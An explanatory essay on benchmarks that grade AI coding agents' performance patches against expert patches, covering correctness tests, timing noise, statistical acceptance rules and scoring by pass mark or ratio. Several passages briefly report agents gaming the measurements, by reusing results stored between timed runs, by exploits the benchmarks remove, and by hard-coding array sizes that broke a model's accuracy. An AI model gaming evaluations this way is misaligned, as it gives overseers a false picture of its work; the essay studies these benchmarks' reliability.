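Ma and colleagues chose correctness tests for SWE-fficiency that run the code the expert changed. The benchmark therefore checks a patch that takes a different approach less closely than one that imitates the expert's, although the different approach is probably riskier.

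Runtime is also only one measure of a program's efficiency. Sarıkayak and colleagues object that existing benchmarks mostly ignore memory. Comparing runtimes is fair enough when two patches use the same method, because they probably use similar amounts of memory. If the methods differ, one patch may be faster because it uses more memory. On GSO's pandas sorting task, OpenAI's o4-mini copied the sort keys into a new two-dimensional array and sorted that. The patch passed, but Shetty and colleagues note that it needs extra memory and repeats logic for missing values that other sorting code could have shared.

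The timing comparison is exact only for the inputs the grader times. In the invented example, the agent's version still compares every record with every other one, so doubling the number of customers quadruples the comparing time, from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds. The expert's indexing time only doubles, from 1 second to 2. Loading the larger file takes 4 seconds in both versions, so the agent's version takes 7.2 seconds in total and the expert's takes 6, which makes the expert's version faster on this file. The order would be much less likely to reverse if both patches used the same method.

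These are good reasons to improve the tests and workloads, but they don't make likeness a better criterion. Graders would have to define likeness, and the text of a patch is a poor guide to it. *FormulaCode* gives the example of replacing a list with a set (a collection that supports fast lookup), which two programmers might write in very different code. Grading by likeness could also reward memorisation, because the experts' patches are public and a model may have seen them in training. An agent that recited one would get full marks. Shetty and colleagues argue that a patch which substantially outperforms the expert's is evidence against this kind of copying.

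### Cases where another method won

Some of the best examples involve how a program's work grows with its input, which programmers describe with O notation. If n is the size of the input, a method takes O(n) time when its running time is at most some constant times n for all large enough n, and O(n²) time when the same holds for n². Comparing every pair among n customer records is O(n²), because it takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, or 499,500 for 1,000 customers and 1,999,000 for 2,000. Looking each record up in an index takes about n steps, which is O(n). The notation leaves out the constant, so an O(n²) method can be faster than an O(n) one on small inputs, as the agent's version was on the original customer file.

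In GSO's task on the image library Pillow, the workload counts the frames in TIFF files, a format that can store several images in one file. The old code stepped through the frames until it ran past the last one. According to Shetty and colleagues, this meant decompressing every frame and took O(n²) time. The expert added a simple check. o4-mini used the structure of the format instead. Each frame has a directory that begins with the number of its entries and ends with the position of the next directory. The agent's code reads the two-byte number, skips 12 bytes per entry, reads the four-byte position, and repeats until there is no next directory. It runs in O(n) time and never opens the images.

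This is better engineering than the expert's check, but the test files had only one to five frames, so the improvement from O(n²) to O(n) can't have mattered much. Most of the measured gain probably came from no longer decoding the images. The better growth rate would matter for a scanned document with hundreds of pages, which the test didn't include.

Another GSO task concerns a pandas function that finds every position at which given values occur in an index. The number of matches isn't known in advance, so the old code reserved space for up to 10,000 results and added room for 10,000 more whenever the space ran out. Growing an array usually means copying it, so a million results would take 99 enlargements and about 49.5 million copied entries. The expert made the space grow by a factor instead of a fixed amount. If it doubled each time, a million results would take seven enlargements and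 about 1.3 million copied entries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's patch avoids enlargements by counting the matches first, reserving exactly the space needed, and then filling it in. This takes extra passes over the data but wastes no memory. Shetty and colleagues count it among the agents' solutions that outperform the human ones, but add that the expert's version was simpler and less invasive.

They list both agents' patches as successes, which under GSO's default rule means each achieved at least 95% of the expert's performance. They don't report how much faster either patch was than the expert's.

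On the pandas dictionary task in SWE-fficiency, GPT-5 mini achieved a speedup of 1.98×, which was 1.43 times the expert's 1.38×. The old code took apart each pair of label and value and built a new pair from the pieces. The expert passed the existing pairs straight to the dictionary. GPT-5 mini converted the whole column into an ordinary Python list in one fast operation and then matched the list with the labels. The expert's patch replaces one line, while the agent's adds a fallback for cases where the fast conversion fails. Ma and colleagues cite the agent's patch as an example of agents' code being harder to maintain, and a maintainer might still prefer the expert's slower version even though the benchmark scores it lower.

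A different method can also pass while doing less than the expert's. One GSO task is to make the web library Tornado write large amounts of data faster. The expert redesigned the buffer, where data waits to be sent. o4-mini added a shortcut that skips the buffer when nothing is waiting, which was enough to pass. According to Shetty and colleagues, the shortcut doesn't help with small writes or writes in quick succession.

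### Expert-relative coverage

Similarity to the expert's patch is still useful for finding out why an agent fell short. Ma and colleagues measured one form of similarity, which they call expert-relative coverage. It measures how much of the expert's saving came from places that the agent also improved.

They ran each workload under a profiler, a tool that records how long a program spends in each function, before and after each patch. A function's saving is the fall in its running time, including the time spent in any functions it calls. They ignored savings below 2% of the expert's total gain, and counted an agent's improvements only in files that the agent had edited. Then

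coverage = expert's saving in functions the agent improved ÷ expert's saving in all functions counted

If an expert saved 6 seconds in one function and 3 in another, and the agent improved only the second, coverage is 3/9, or 33%. The same calculation for whole files shows whether the agent at least worked in the right file.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the SWE-agent software, coverage was 63% by file and 30% by function. So 37% of the expert's saving came from files where the agent achieved nothing significant, and another 33% came from files where the agent did make a significant saving, but in different functions. Function coverage ranged from 25% to 31% across the five combinations of model and agent software, and the 68% figure for savings that the agents missed comes from this measure. In one pandas task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet optimised a function in a different file, deeper in the chain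 of calls than the expert's, and missed most of the available saving.

The share of the expert's gains that agents missed may be well below 68%, because the published formula can count the same saving twice in the expert's total. Suppose the developer of the customer library saved 9 seconds in a comparison function, and a second function in the same file calls it. The caller's running time also falls by 9 seconds, so the expert's total becomes 18. Ma and colleagues avoid double counting for agents by crediting them only with the deepest functions they improved, but the formula doesn't apply this rule to the expert's total. An agent that submitted the expert's own patch would therefore score 9/18, or 50%. The figures for whole files don't have this problem, since the expert's own patch would score 100%.

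Coverage would be a poor grade because it can be too low for a fast patch and too high for a slow one. The agent that rewrote the name-tidying helper beat the expert, but its coverage is zero because it worked in a file the expert didn't touch. Another agent might cut 0.2 seconds from the comparison function the expert sped up, which just clears the 2% threshold. The formula uses the expert's saving in that function, not the agent's, so this agent would get the same coverage as the expert even though the script still takes 11.8 seconds. Coverage shows where an agent worked, which helps a researcher who already knows that the patch was too slow.

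It is harder to say whether working in the wrong place caused the slow patches. Ma and colleagues think it explains much of the shortfall, which is plausible. But their averages combine patches that beat the expert's with patches that didn't, so they don't show whether the faster patches had higher coverage.

All five combinations used models from 2025, and agents' optimisation practice has changed since. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) compares 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 by humans, collected up to June 2026, and finds that the agents' practice has become increasingly similar to the humans'.

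### Strategy and execution

An agent may fall short of the expert's speed because it chose the wrong strategy, either changing the wrong code or making the wrong kind of improvement. It may also choose a good strategy but execute it poorly, writing code that breaks or that achieves only part of the possible speedup.

Shetty and colleagues tried to separate the two in 2025 by giving the agent the strategy. They showed o4-mini the expert's patch for each task and had it write five plans, each with up to ten points explaining the bottleneck and naming the files to change. They told it not to reveal in the plans that a solution already existed. One published plan, for multiplying vectors in numpy, covers which Python function to replace with C code, which C files to extend, and when to call an existing library of fast mathematical routines. o4-mini then attempted the tasks with these plans.

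With plans, o4-mini matched the expert on only 5.7% of tasks in a single attempt. Without them, every model in the main experiment, including o4-mini, had scored below 5%. With five attempts per task, the plans improved the result by 9%. The plans already specified where to work and what to do, so most of the remaining failures were presumably in execution. This is good evidence about o4-mini, which was weak at low-level code, but not about later models. A plan written by a model may also omit the detail that made the expert's patch fast.

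*ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer agents. Its 54 tasks come from vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run large language models for many users at once. Unlike the three main benchmarks, it checks whether each patch resembles the human one, using a language model to judge whether they target the same or related code. Four agents made 156 attempts at the vLLM tasks. The model judged that 126 targeted the right code, but only 44 of those came within 5% of the human patch's performance or beat it. The agent that most often copied the human approach had the lowest success rate, and the agent with the highest rate rarely copied it. On the SGLang tasks, however, the agents that followed the human approach did far better.

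These agents found the right code much more often than the ones Ma and colleagues studied, probably because each task description specified the bottleneck to address. The researchers also used a single model as the judge and did not check its decisions against human ones.

Nangia and colleagues use the likeness judgement to exclude "lucky wins", where an agent reaches the human's speed by changing unrelated code. In one of these, the agent hard-coded certain array sizes, and the language model's accuracy on a test fell from 32% to 0%. The accuracy test exposed the fault without any reference to the human's method, so this case doesn't show that grading likeness is necessary. A patch that reached the same speed by changing code in an unexpected place and kept the model's accuracy would be a good optimisation.

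In their 2026 audit, Chen and colleagues examined stronger submissions, collected up to 30 April 2026. On 66 tasks, none of ten public submissions had matched the expert. For each of these tasks, they took the fastest correct patch and had GPT-5.5 assign it and the expert's patch to broad categories, such as a better algorithm or better use of memory. They checked the labels against the code by hand.

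| Best patch compared with the expert's | Tasks | Median share of expert's speedup | Tasks at 90–100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same category | 32 | 89.8% | 16 |
| Different category | 32 | 81.1% | 11 |

The other two patches contained no visible optimisation. Choosing the expert's category seems to help a little, but 32 patches in that category still fell short, four of them with less than half of the expert's speedup. Eleven patches from another category came within 10% of the expert. Chen and colleagues conclude that mismatched strategy is not the main reason these tasks remain unsolved, and that agents often have a useful idea but don't apply it broadly or carefully enough.

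I think this is right about the 66 tasks, but it doesn't extend to optimisation in general. If choosing the expert's category usually led to a match, most of the evidence would be in the 384 tasks that some agent had already solved, which the comparison leaves out. The categories are also broad. Two patches can both improve the algorithm and have nothing else in common, so some of the 32 may have used a worse strategy in the same category.

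Strategy and execution are also hard to separate in practice, because an agent can discover a better strategy while carrying out a poor one. *PerfAgent*, from July 2026, traces GPT-5.1 through the numpy text-replacement task that o4-mini had failed. After each attempt, the agent received test results and a new profile of where the code spent its time. Its first two patches added shortcuts to the existing code and reached 1.40× and 2.36×. The profiles still showed that most of the time went to handling strings one by one, so the agent wrote a dedicated C routine that reached 5.56×, then refined it to 5.87×. It arrived at the expert's approach without being given the expert's plan. The same model under OpenHands, without this feedback, stopped at the first shortcut that worked.

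Across all GSO tasks, with exploits removed, the feedback raised GPT-5.1's rate of matching the expert from 19.6% to 39.2%. Taking the best of five ordinary attempts gave only 26.5% and cost more than three times as much. In many of GPT-5.1's failures that look like a poor choice of strategy, the agent stopped before it had measured enough to find a better one.

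## Timing programs reliably enough to compare them

Every speedup is a ratio of two measured times, and a program rarely takes exactly the same time twice. The customer script might take 12 seconds on one run, 11.9 on the next and 12.4 on the one after. This variation hardly matters when a patch cuts the time to 3 seconds, but it matters a great deal when the expert's patch takes 3 seconds and the agent's takes 3.1, or when the expert's improvement is only a few percent.

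### Why the same program takes different times

Chen and colleagues attribute the variation to scheduling, caches, competition for memory and processor design. All of these except processor design can change between runs on the same machine.

Scheduling is how the operating system shares the processor's cores among the programs that are ready to run. If the operating system briefly pauses the customer script to run another program, the clock keeps running while the script does nothing.

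A cache is a small, fast memory on the processor that holds recently used data. Reading from main memory can take around a hundred times as long as reading from the fastest cache, so a run whose data is already in the cache finishes sooner. The cores also share a connection to main memory, so a program on one core that moves a lot of data through it slows programs on the others.

When a benchmark moves to a machine with a newer processor, programs usually run faster, but not all by the same factor. The new processor may double the speed of arithmetic but barely speed up a program that spends its time waiting for memory.

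These disturbances affect short programs most. A delay of 10 milliseconds adds about 3.6% to a 0.28-second test, the average in SWE-Perf, but only 0.2% to a 4.47-second workload, the average in SWE-fficiency. In the runtimes that He and colleagues collected to build SWE-Perf, the standard deviation averaged 11% of the mean.

### Reducing the noise

Ma and colleagues take the most elaborate precautions. They grade many SWE-fficiency tasks at once on a single Google Cloud machine with 64 virtual processors, which saves time but could let the tasks interfere with one another. They therefore give each task four virtual processors on its own physical cores, and 16 GB of memory from the bank nearest those cores. The software that manages the containers runs on other cores. They also build every container in advance, so that no packages are being installed while a workload is timed.

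This removes much of the interference but probably not all of it, because cores on the same chip usually still share the largest cache and the connection to main memory.

The harness then repeats each measurement a number of times that depends on the workload. One script for the dask library runs five times, while a numpy script that multiplies tiny arrays runs in 10,000 batches of 100. A single multiplication would be too short to time well.

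When a program is timed repeatedly, it may keep results from one run and reuse them in the next, making the later run faster even though the code is no better. SWE-fficiency's harness avoids this by starting each repetition in a new process from the same initial state. Ma and colleagues added this mainly to stop agents from exploiting stored results, but it also ensures that all the repetitions measure the same thing.

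The benchmarks differ on warm-up, the practice of running a program a few times before timing it. He and colleagues run three tests first, to avoid counting one-off start-up time. Ma and colleagues use warm-up only where the expert's own timing script did, because maintainers accepted the patch based on that script. Both choices are reasonable, since warm runs give steadier numbers, but someone who runs the customer script once a day always gets a cold run.

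Running each repetition in a new process can undo some of the warm-up. For example, one workload for the library scipy runs 200 times and averages only the last 100. With a new process each time, those last 100 runs can't use anything the program stored during the first 100.

### When a gain counts as real

Some timing noise remains even with a careful set-up, so each benchmark has a rule for accepting a reference patch. GSO requires a speedup of at least 1.2×, or 1.1× where a task has few tests. SWE-fficiency requires a time saving of more than two standard deviations, and SWE-Perf uses a statistical test with a 5% minimum gain. The same patch can pass one of these rules and fail another.

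Suppose a second developer makes a modest improvement to the customer script. Five runs of the base program take 11.8, 11.9, 12.0, 12.1 and 12.2 seconds, and five runs of the patched program take 10.8, 10.9, 11.0, 11.1 and 11.2. The mean falls by 8.3%, from 12 seconds to 11.

Under SWE-fficiency's rule, the patch has to save more than 0.32 seconds, which is twice the 0.16-second standard deviation of the patched runtimes. It saves one second, so it passes.

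SWE-Perf uses the Mann–Whitney test, which depends on the order of the runtimes but not on the distances between them. It compares every patched run with every base run, which gives 25 pairs here, and counts how often the patched run was faster. In this example, the patched run was faster in all 25 pairs. If the patch had no effect, every ordering of the ten runs would be equally likely, and the probability of this result would be 1 in 252, which gives a p-value of 0.004.

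A low p-value shows that the patched program is faster, but not by how much. He and colleagues therefore repeat the test with all the base runtimes shortened by 1%, then by 2%, and so on. The patch's minimum gain is the largest reduction at which the patched program is still faster with a p-value below 0.1.

| Handicap | Base runtimes after the handicap (seconds) | Pairs won by the patch | p-value |
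|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.80 to 12.20 | 25 of 25 | 0.004 |
| 5% | 11.21 to 11.59 | 25 of 25 | 0.004 |
| 6% | 11.09 to 11.47 | 22 of 25 | 0.028 |
| 7% | 10.97 to 11.35 | 19 of 25 | 0.111 |

The patch still counts as faster with a handicap of 6% but not 7%, so its minimum gain is 6%, a little less than the 8.3% by which the mean fell. SWE-Perf would keep the task because 6% is above its 5% threshold. Of the three rules, GSO's is the only one these ten measurements fail, because 12/11 is a speedup of just 1.09×.

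The real procedure uses 20 runs of each version and first discards outliers, which are runtimes far outside the middle half of the measurements. The published formula for this has a minus sign where it needs a plus, presumably a misprint, and as written would discard about three quarters of the data. Using the order of the runtimes gives further protection against outliers. If an interruption had made the slowest patched run take 30 seconds, the patched program's mean runtime would be longer than the base program's, but the patched program would still be faster in 20 of the 25 pairs, with a p-value of 0.075.

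SWE-fficiency's rule is strict in one respect, although it looks cruder. It uses the scatter of individual runs, which more repetitions don't reduce, even though they make the average more precise. With 10,000 repetitions, the average is about 100 times as precise as a single run, so an ordinary statistical test would accept far smaller gains than this rule does.

None of these rules can detect a disturbance that lasts for a whole set of runs. If a neighbouring program is busy during all 20 base runs and stops before the patched runs begin, a patch that does not speed up the program will look reliably faster. Alternating runs of the two versions would help, and so would repeating the whole comparison on another day or machine.

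GSO and SWE-fficiency use their rules only to select tasks. SWE-Perf also uses its handicap procedure to score agents, and He and colleagues time the base program again when scoring agents instead of relying on old measurements.

### Timing both patches on the same machine

Comparing the agent's speedup with the expert's cancels out the effect of some differences between machines. On a machine that runs everything at half the speed, the customer script takes 24 seconds before any change, 6 seconds with the expert's patch and 8 seconds with the slower agent's patch from the first example. All three times double, so the agent's speedup ratio is still 0.75.

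The cancellation depends on both patches slowing down by the same factor, which is likely if they use similar methods but may not happen otherwise. Suppose another agent speeds up the customer script with a 40 MB lookup table. On a processor with a 64 MB cache, the table fits and the script takes 2.8 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for the expert's patch. On a processor with a 30 MB cache, the script has to keep fetching data from main memory and takes 4 seconds, while the expert's patch, which needs little memory, still takes 3. The agent's speedup ratio falls from 1.07 to 0.75, so under GSO the same patch passes on the first machine and fails on the second.

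A patch's speedup may also depend on the number of cores, if it splits work between them, or on particular processor instructions. Some processors can handle 16 numbers in one instruction, while others handle eight. Code written for the 16-number instructions loses its advantage on a processor without them, or doesn't run at all.

### Replaying 740 reference patches on four kinds of machine

Chen and colleagues' July 2026 audit begins by testing whether the experts' gains hold on different machines. They timed all 740 reference patches from the three benchmarks against their base programs on four types of Google Cloud machine. All four had 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory, but the processors were an Intel model that Google introduced in 2019, an AMD model from 2021, an Intel model from 2024 and an AMD model from 2025. GSO and SWE-fficiency originally ran on the oldest type. The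 audit replayed each patch three times on each type, for a total of 12 replays.

They kept each benchmark's own workloads and applied two standards. The milder one requires the reference patch to be faster than the base program by any amount in all 12 replays. The stricter one requires the patch to meet the benchmark's original rule for a real gain in all 12.

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
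|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Usable result in every replay | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Faster than base in every replay | 91 (89%) | 48 (34%) | 470 (94%) |
| Original rule met in every replay | 39 (38%) | 11 (8%) | 411 (83%) |
| Median change in runtime | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Median standard deviation across replays, in percentage points | 3.81 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

The stricter standard is very demanding because one failure in 12 replays excludes a task. A patch with a 95% chance of meeting the rule in each replay, independently of the others, would meet it in all 12 only 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be undercounting usable tasks, but accept this because they want only stable targets for their later analyses.

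It is also not equally strict for all three benchmarks. A GSO task has several tests, and each must keep its minimum speedup in every replay, so a task with five tests has 60 chances to fail. A SWE-fficiency task has one workload, and its speedup only has to be distinguishable from noise. On 52 GSO tasks, the expert's patch was faster than the base program in every replay but fell below the minimum speedup at least once. This would happen if one test's speedup dropped from 1.25× on the original machine to 1.18× on another. The expert's improvement on these tasks is still real, so the 39 understates how many GSO tasks are usable, and the 91 is probably a better guide.

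Six tasks failed to give a usable result in at least one replay. The two in SWE-Perf lacked required software. In GSO, one patch failed its equivalence check, one task needed outside data that was missing, one couldn't decode an image, and one depended on processor instructions that weren't available on every machine. Chen and colleagues don't say which machine lacked those instructions. The most likely one is the AMD model from 2021, because it completed one task fewer than the others and is the only one of the four without a set of wide instructions called AVX-512.

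They reported all six cases to the benchmarks' maintainers. As of late August, the public GSO news list kept by Shetty and colleagues had no entries after February 2026, so it included no response to the audit.

### Why SWE-Perf's gains almost vanished

Even the milder count is low for SWE-Perf because its gains are so small that a slight shift can erase them. In 101 of the 138 tasks that ran, the median change was within five percentage points of zero. Unusually noisy timing isn't the cause, since SWE-Perf's results varied less across the replays than those of the other two benchmarks.

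Chen and colleagues calculated the SWE-Perf median of 0.03% from the benchmark's own score, the largest handicap at which a patch still tests as faster, rather than from raw runtimes. A patch that saves 3% can score zero if its timings are too scattered to prove the saving. The figures for GSO and SWE-fficiency come from ordinary speedups, with no such deduction. The typical SWE-Perf patch may therefore save somewhat more than 0.03%, and the contrast with 54% and 56% is slightly exaggerated. The score may also partly explain the low variation, since it counts every unproven gain as zero.

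The drop since the benchmark was built is still very large. Every test that He and colleagues selected had a minimum gain above 5% by the same kind of measure, so the median must have been above 5% too. Luck in the original selection of tests probably explains part of the drop, and hardware may explain another part. He and colleagues used two machines with 256 logical cores each. None of the audit's machines matches that set-up, whereas its four machine types included one used originally for GSO and one for SWE-fficiency. Separate counts for each machine type would help distinguish the two explanations.

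On ordinary cloud machines, the expert's patch would score close to zero on most SWE-Perf tasks, so an agent that scored zero would appear to have matched the expert.

### The benchmarks' own stability studies

Ma and colleagues got much more reassuring results on SWE-fficiency. They timed the experts' patches and one set of patches from each of three agents, running everything three times on their usual type of machine. The experts' overall score should be exactly 1, and it came out as 1.000, 0.9986 and 1.0026. The standard deviation was less than 0.5% of the score for the agents too.

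This doesn't conflict with the audit, which changed the processor and examined one task at a time. Ma and colleagues kept the processor fixed and examined a score combining 498 tasks, so errors on individual tasks could cancel out. Their study is good evidence that a second laboratory with the same patches and the same type of machine would get almost the same score. The audit found that most SWE-fficiency targets also remain valid on other processors.

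But they also conclude that differences between agents in their ranking reflect "genuine capability gaps" and not measurement noise. The study supports only the part about measurement noise. An agent that attempts the same task twice will usually write two different patches, and Ma and colleagues ran each agent only once per task. Timing the same patch three times does not measure that variation, which could easily be larger than 0.5%. Other factors may also change scores substantially, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets about 0.048 in the stability study and 0.024 in the main results, and the paper does not explain the difference.

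Shetty and colleagues claim that GSO's pass rate, the share of tasks on which agents matched the expert, does not depend on the machine as long as each task has enough computing resources. They timed agents' patches on three machines, with 16, 32 and 64 cores. The speedups over the base program could differ considerably between machines, which they attribute to differences in processors, cache sizes and memory bandwidth.

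That is plausible, since comparing the two patches on the same machine cancels much of the difference between machines. But the agents of 2025 were a weak test of the claim. None passed more than 5% of tasks in a single attempt, and most of their patches were presumably so much slower than the expert's that changing machines could not have made them pass. The result is weak evidence about later agents, whose patches are often close to the pass mark.

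Judging by the audit's figures, GSO's pass mark seems to leave little margin for timing variation. The median GSO reference patch removes 54% of the runtime and leaves 46%. A standard deviation of 3.81 percentage points across replays is therefore about 8% of the remaining runtime, while the pass mark lets an agent fall only 5% short of the expert. Much of that variation would cancel out in the comparison if the agent used the expert's method, but less would if it used a different one.

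A direct test of GSO's claim would time both the agents' and the experts' patches on all four types of machine and count how many verdicts change. The audit replayed only the experts' reference patches across machines. When Chen and colleagues then counted how many tasks agents had matched, they included only the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose targets had held up in every replay.

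## Scoring one task by pass mark or by ratio

The harness times the base program, the expert's patch and the agent's patch. GSO and SWE-fficiency both compare the agent's runtime with the expert's. GSO then records only whether the agent came close enough to the expert, while SWE-fficiency uses the ratio as the task's score.

For SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues define the speedup ratio (SR) as the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. If B, E and A are the runtimes of the base program, the expert's version and the agent's version, then for a patch that passes the correctness tests

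SR = (B/A) ÷ (B/E) = E/A

The base runtime appears in both speedups, so it cancels in SR. In SWE-fficiency's example, the expert achieves a 5× speedup and the agent 1.2×, so SR is 1.2/5, or 0.24. If the base program took 60 seconds, the expert's version would take 12 and the agent's 50, and 12/50 is also 0.24. The base runtime matters only when a patch fails, because SWE-fficiency then scores the program as if it were unchanged.

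GSO's rule is called Opt_p. On a task with a single test it would be

Opt_p = pass if E/A ≥ p and the patch is correct, otherwise fail

With the default p of 0.95, an agent working on the customer script must cut the runtime to 3/0.95, or about 3.16 seconds. A version that takes 3.1 seconds passes and one that takes 3.2 seconds fails. Under SWE-fficiency's rule, the same two versions would get SRs of 0.97 and 0.94.

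The expert's runtime plays no part in SWE-Perf's score. He and colleagues use their handicap procedure to find the minimum gain on each unit test, and a task's score is the average over its n tests:

P = (gain on test 1 + … + gain on test n) ÷ n

Gains of 6%, 3% and 0% give a score of 3%. The paper reports the experts' average next to the agents', but a patch that gains 3% gets the same score whether the expert gained 3% or 60%. The rule also ignores slowdowns. The procedure starts with no handicap and stops if the patched program isn't reliably faster, so the lowest possible gain is zero. With two tests, a patch that cuts one test's runtime by 40% and doubles the other's would score 20%.

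### Averaging several tests within a task

SWE-fficiency has one workload per task, so E/A is the whole calculation. GSO has several tests per task and needs an average. Shetty and colleagues calculate the agent's speedup over the expert on each test and take the harmonic mean:

S = n ÷ (A₁/E₁ + A₂/E₂ + … + Aₙ/Eₙ)

The patch passes if it is correct and S is at least p. Suppose a task has three tests.

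| Test | Expert's time (seconds) | Agent's time (seconds) | E/A | A/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 1.11 | 0.90 |

The last column adds up to 3.15, and 3/3.15 is 0.952, so the patch just passes. If the second test had taken 5.1 seconds instead of 5, the result would have been 0.945, a fail.

Both versions take 16 seconds in total, yet the agent scores below 1. The formula gives every test equal weight, however long it runs, so losing a second on the 4-second test lowers the score more than gaining a second on the 10-second test raises it.

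Earlier work on code optimisation often used the geometric mean, which multiplies n speedups together and takes the nth root. Shetty and colleagues rejected it because it can give a high score to a patch that makes the code slower overall. For example, a patch with speedups of 0.1 on one test and 1,000 on another has a geometric mean of 10, the square root of 100. But if both tests originally took one second, they now take 10 seconds and a thousandth of a second, so the total has risen from 2 seconds to about 10. The harmonic mean is 2/(10 + 0.001), or about 0.2, which matches this fivefold slowdown. It can't rise above 0.2 while the first speedup stays at 0.1, however fast the second test becomes. The arithmetic mean is even worse than the geometric, at about 500. Shetty and colleagues report that agents do make lopsided optimisations like this.

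Shetty and colleagues also considered a geometric mean with a penalty for uneven results, but rejected it for the opposite reason. Suppose an agent matches the expert on one test and is 1,000 times faster on another. With the penalty at a moderate setting, this mean gives about 0.08, so a patch that was never slower than the expert's would fail. The harmonic mean gives almost 2. They wanted only serious slowdowns to count against a patch, not large gains on minor tests.

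The harmonic mean limits how much a gain on one test can offset a loss on another, but still allows some offsetting. Sarıkayak and colleagues object that GSO's single figure hides where a speedup came from and can mask slowdowns at particular input sizes. Suppose two tests each take one second with the expert's patch, and take 0.5 and 1.6 seconds with the agent's. The harmonic mean is 2/2.1, or 0.952, and the agent's patch passes. If the second test took 1.5 seconds on the base program, the agent's patch has made that operation slower than it was originally. The published formula doesn't include the base runtime, so the score can't reveal this. Requiring every test to run at least as fast as it did on the base program, with a small allowance for timing noise, would solve the problem.

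### One pandas patch under both rules

The two rules differ most on patches that help a good deal but fall well short of the expert's, as in the SWE-fficiency task pandas-50524. The task is to speed up comparisons between columns of data stored in a format called Arrow, which produce a list of true and false values, some of which may be missing. The expert avoided a slow conversion, filling the gaps with "false" and keeping a separate record of which entries were missing, and achieved a 20.5× speedup. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut for data with no missing values and achieved 2.3×.

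For data with missing values, Claude's patch simplified the code but kept the slow conversion. The two patches do almost the same work when no values are missing, so the large gap between them suggests the workload contained missing values.

The SR is 2.3/20.5, or about 0.11, so the agent gets 11% of full marks for more than halving the runtime. Under GSO's rule the patch would fail and score nothing, because its runtime is about nine times the expert's. It would pass only if p were 0.11 or lower.

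### Arguments for a pass mark

A pass is easy to interpret because it means the patch was correct and about as fast as the expert's. Chen and colleagues describe GSO as weighting every task equally. With 102 tasks, each success adds 0.98 points to the score out of 100, whether the expert's speedup was 1.5× or 500×, so one extraordinary result can't make up for many poor ones. A huge speedup obtained by an exploit also counts no more than any other pass.

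The drawback of a pass mark is that it scores a near miss the same as no progress. On nine of the GSO tasks with stable targets, none of the ten agents that Chen and colleagues compared matched the expert. The best correct patches for these tasks reached a median of 85.3% of the expert's speedup. An agent that reached 90% on all nine would have done useful work but earned no points for those tasks.

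Timing noise also matters more near a pass mark. If p were exactly 1 and an agent submitted the expert's own patch, the patch would fail about half the time, because either copy could happen to run slightly faster. GSO's default of 0.95 leaves some room for this. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics simulations on graphics processors, instead requires a speedup of more than 1.05 over the reference program for its strictest mark, because a result just above 1 could be noise. A patch that only equals the reference will usually pass GSO's mark, which is better for deciding whether an agent has caught up with an expert, and fail GPUPhysBench's, which is better for deciding whether it has overtaken one.

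Another advantage is that p is adjustable. GSO's public leaderboard calls it a "knob" for difficulty. At p = 0 a patch only has to be correct, and at p = 1 it must also be at least as fast as the expert's. In the original tests, Claude 4 passed 70% of tasks at p = 0 but fewer than 5% at p = 0.95, because most of its correct patches were too slow.

The choice of p is partly arbitrary, and it can change how far apart two agents appear to be. Claude 4 was 25 points ahead of o4-mini at p = 0, but both were below 5% at the default p. Shetty and colleagues therefore publish a curve of results for different values of p, and GPUPhysBench reports results at p = 0.5, 0.9 and 1.05. A full curve shows how many patches reached each fraction of the expert's speed, so it keeps nearly all the information in the individual ratios. But most readers will look at one headline number, which still depends on the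 choice of p.

Low values of p are also misleading because an unchanged program passes whenever the expert's speedup is less than 1/p, a problem that neither source discusses. At p = 0.5, a do-nothing agent would pass every task where the expert's speedup was less than 2×. When Chen and colleagues replayed GSO's reference patches, the median patch removed 54% of the runtime, a speedup of about 2.2×, so at p = 0.45 a do-nothing agent could pass up to about half the benchmark. The default of p = 0.95 is safe because GSO's minimum speedups for reference patches are all above 1/0.95, or about 1.05×.

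### Arguments for a ratio

A ratio distinguishes a near miss from a poor attempt. The customer script scores 0.75 at 4 seconds and 0.5 at 6, but both versions would fail under GSO. A ratio also gives credit for beating the expert. On the matplotlib rotation task, the expert's speedup was 1.9× and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 2.4×. Ma and colleagues report an SR of 1.29 for this result. Under GSO's rule, this patch would score the same as one that only matched the expert.

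Ma and colleagues chose a ratio mainly to keep the benchmark useful for a long time. They argue that the percentage of tasks solved is close to 0% for weak agents and close to 100% for strong ones, which makes agents hard to compare at either end. With a ratio, an agent that already matches the expert on every task can still improve its score.

They are right about the ends of the scale, but scores on a benchmark can stay between them for a long time. Their own results include the share of tasks on which each model's patch was faster than the expert's, which amounts to a pass mark of about 1. That share ranged from 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 52% for GPT-5.2. On GSO, the eight agents that Chen and colleagues found on both leaderboards in April 2026 scored between 4% and 41%, so a pass mark separated them well. The argument for a ratio becomes stronger as agents' scores approach the top of the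 scale.

The extra credit for beating an expert can also be misleading, because the margin may depend on the workload. In the matplotlib task, Claude's patch stores the most recent rotation and reuses it if the next request uses the same angle. This helps a program that repeatedly rotates by the same angle, but not one that uses a new angle each time. The expert's method avoids slow array operations at any angle. With several varied tests, the score would depend less on one such shortcut.

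A more basic problem with partial credit is that it doesn't start from zero. An agent that changes nothing gets an SR of 1 divided by the expert's speedup. On pandas-50524 that is 0.05, so Claude's 0.11 means it more than doubled the program's speed. On the pandas dictionary task, where the expert gained only 1.38×, an agent that changes nothing gets 0.72. Comparing scores across tasks can therefore make an agent that did nothing look better than one that made real progress.

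This happens because the base runtime cancels out. SR measures how close the agent's runtime is to the expert's, and when the expert's speedup is small, the base program is already close.

### Success within several attempts

Because an agent's patches vary between attempts, one attempt may pass and another fail. Shetty and colleagues allow for this with a measure called Opt@K:

Opt@K = tasks with at least one passing patch in K attempts ÷ all tasks

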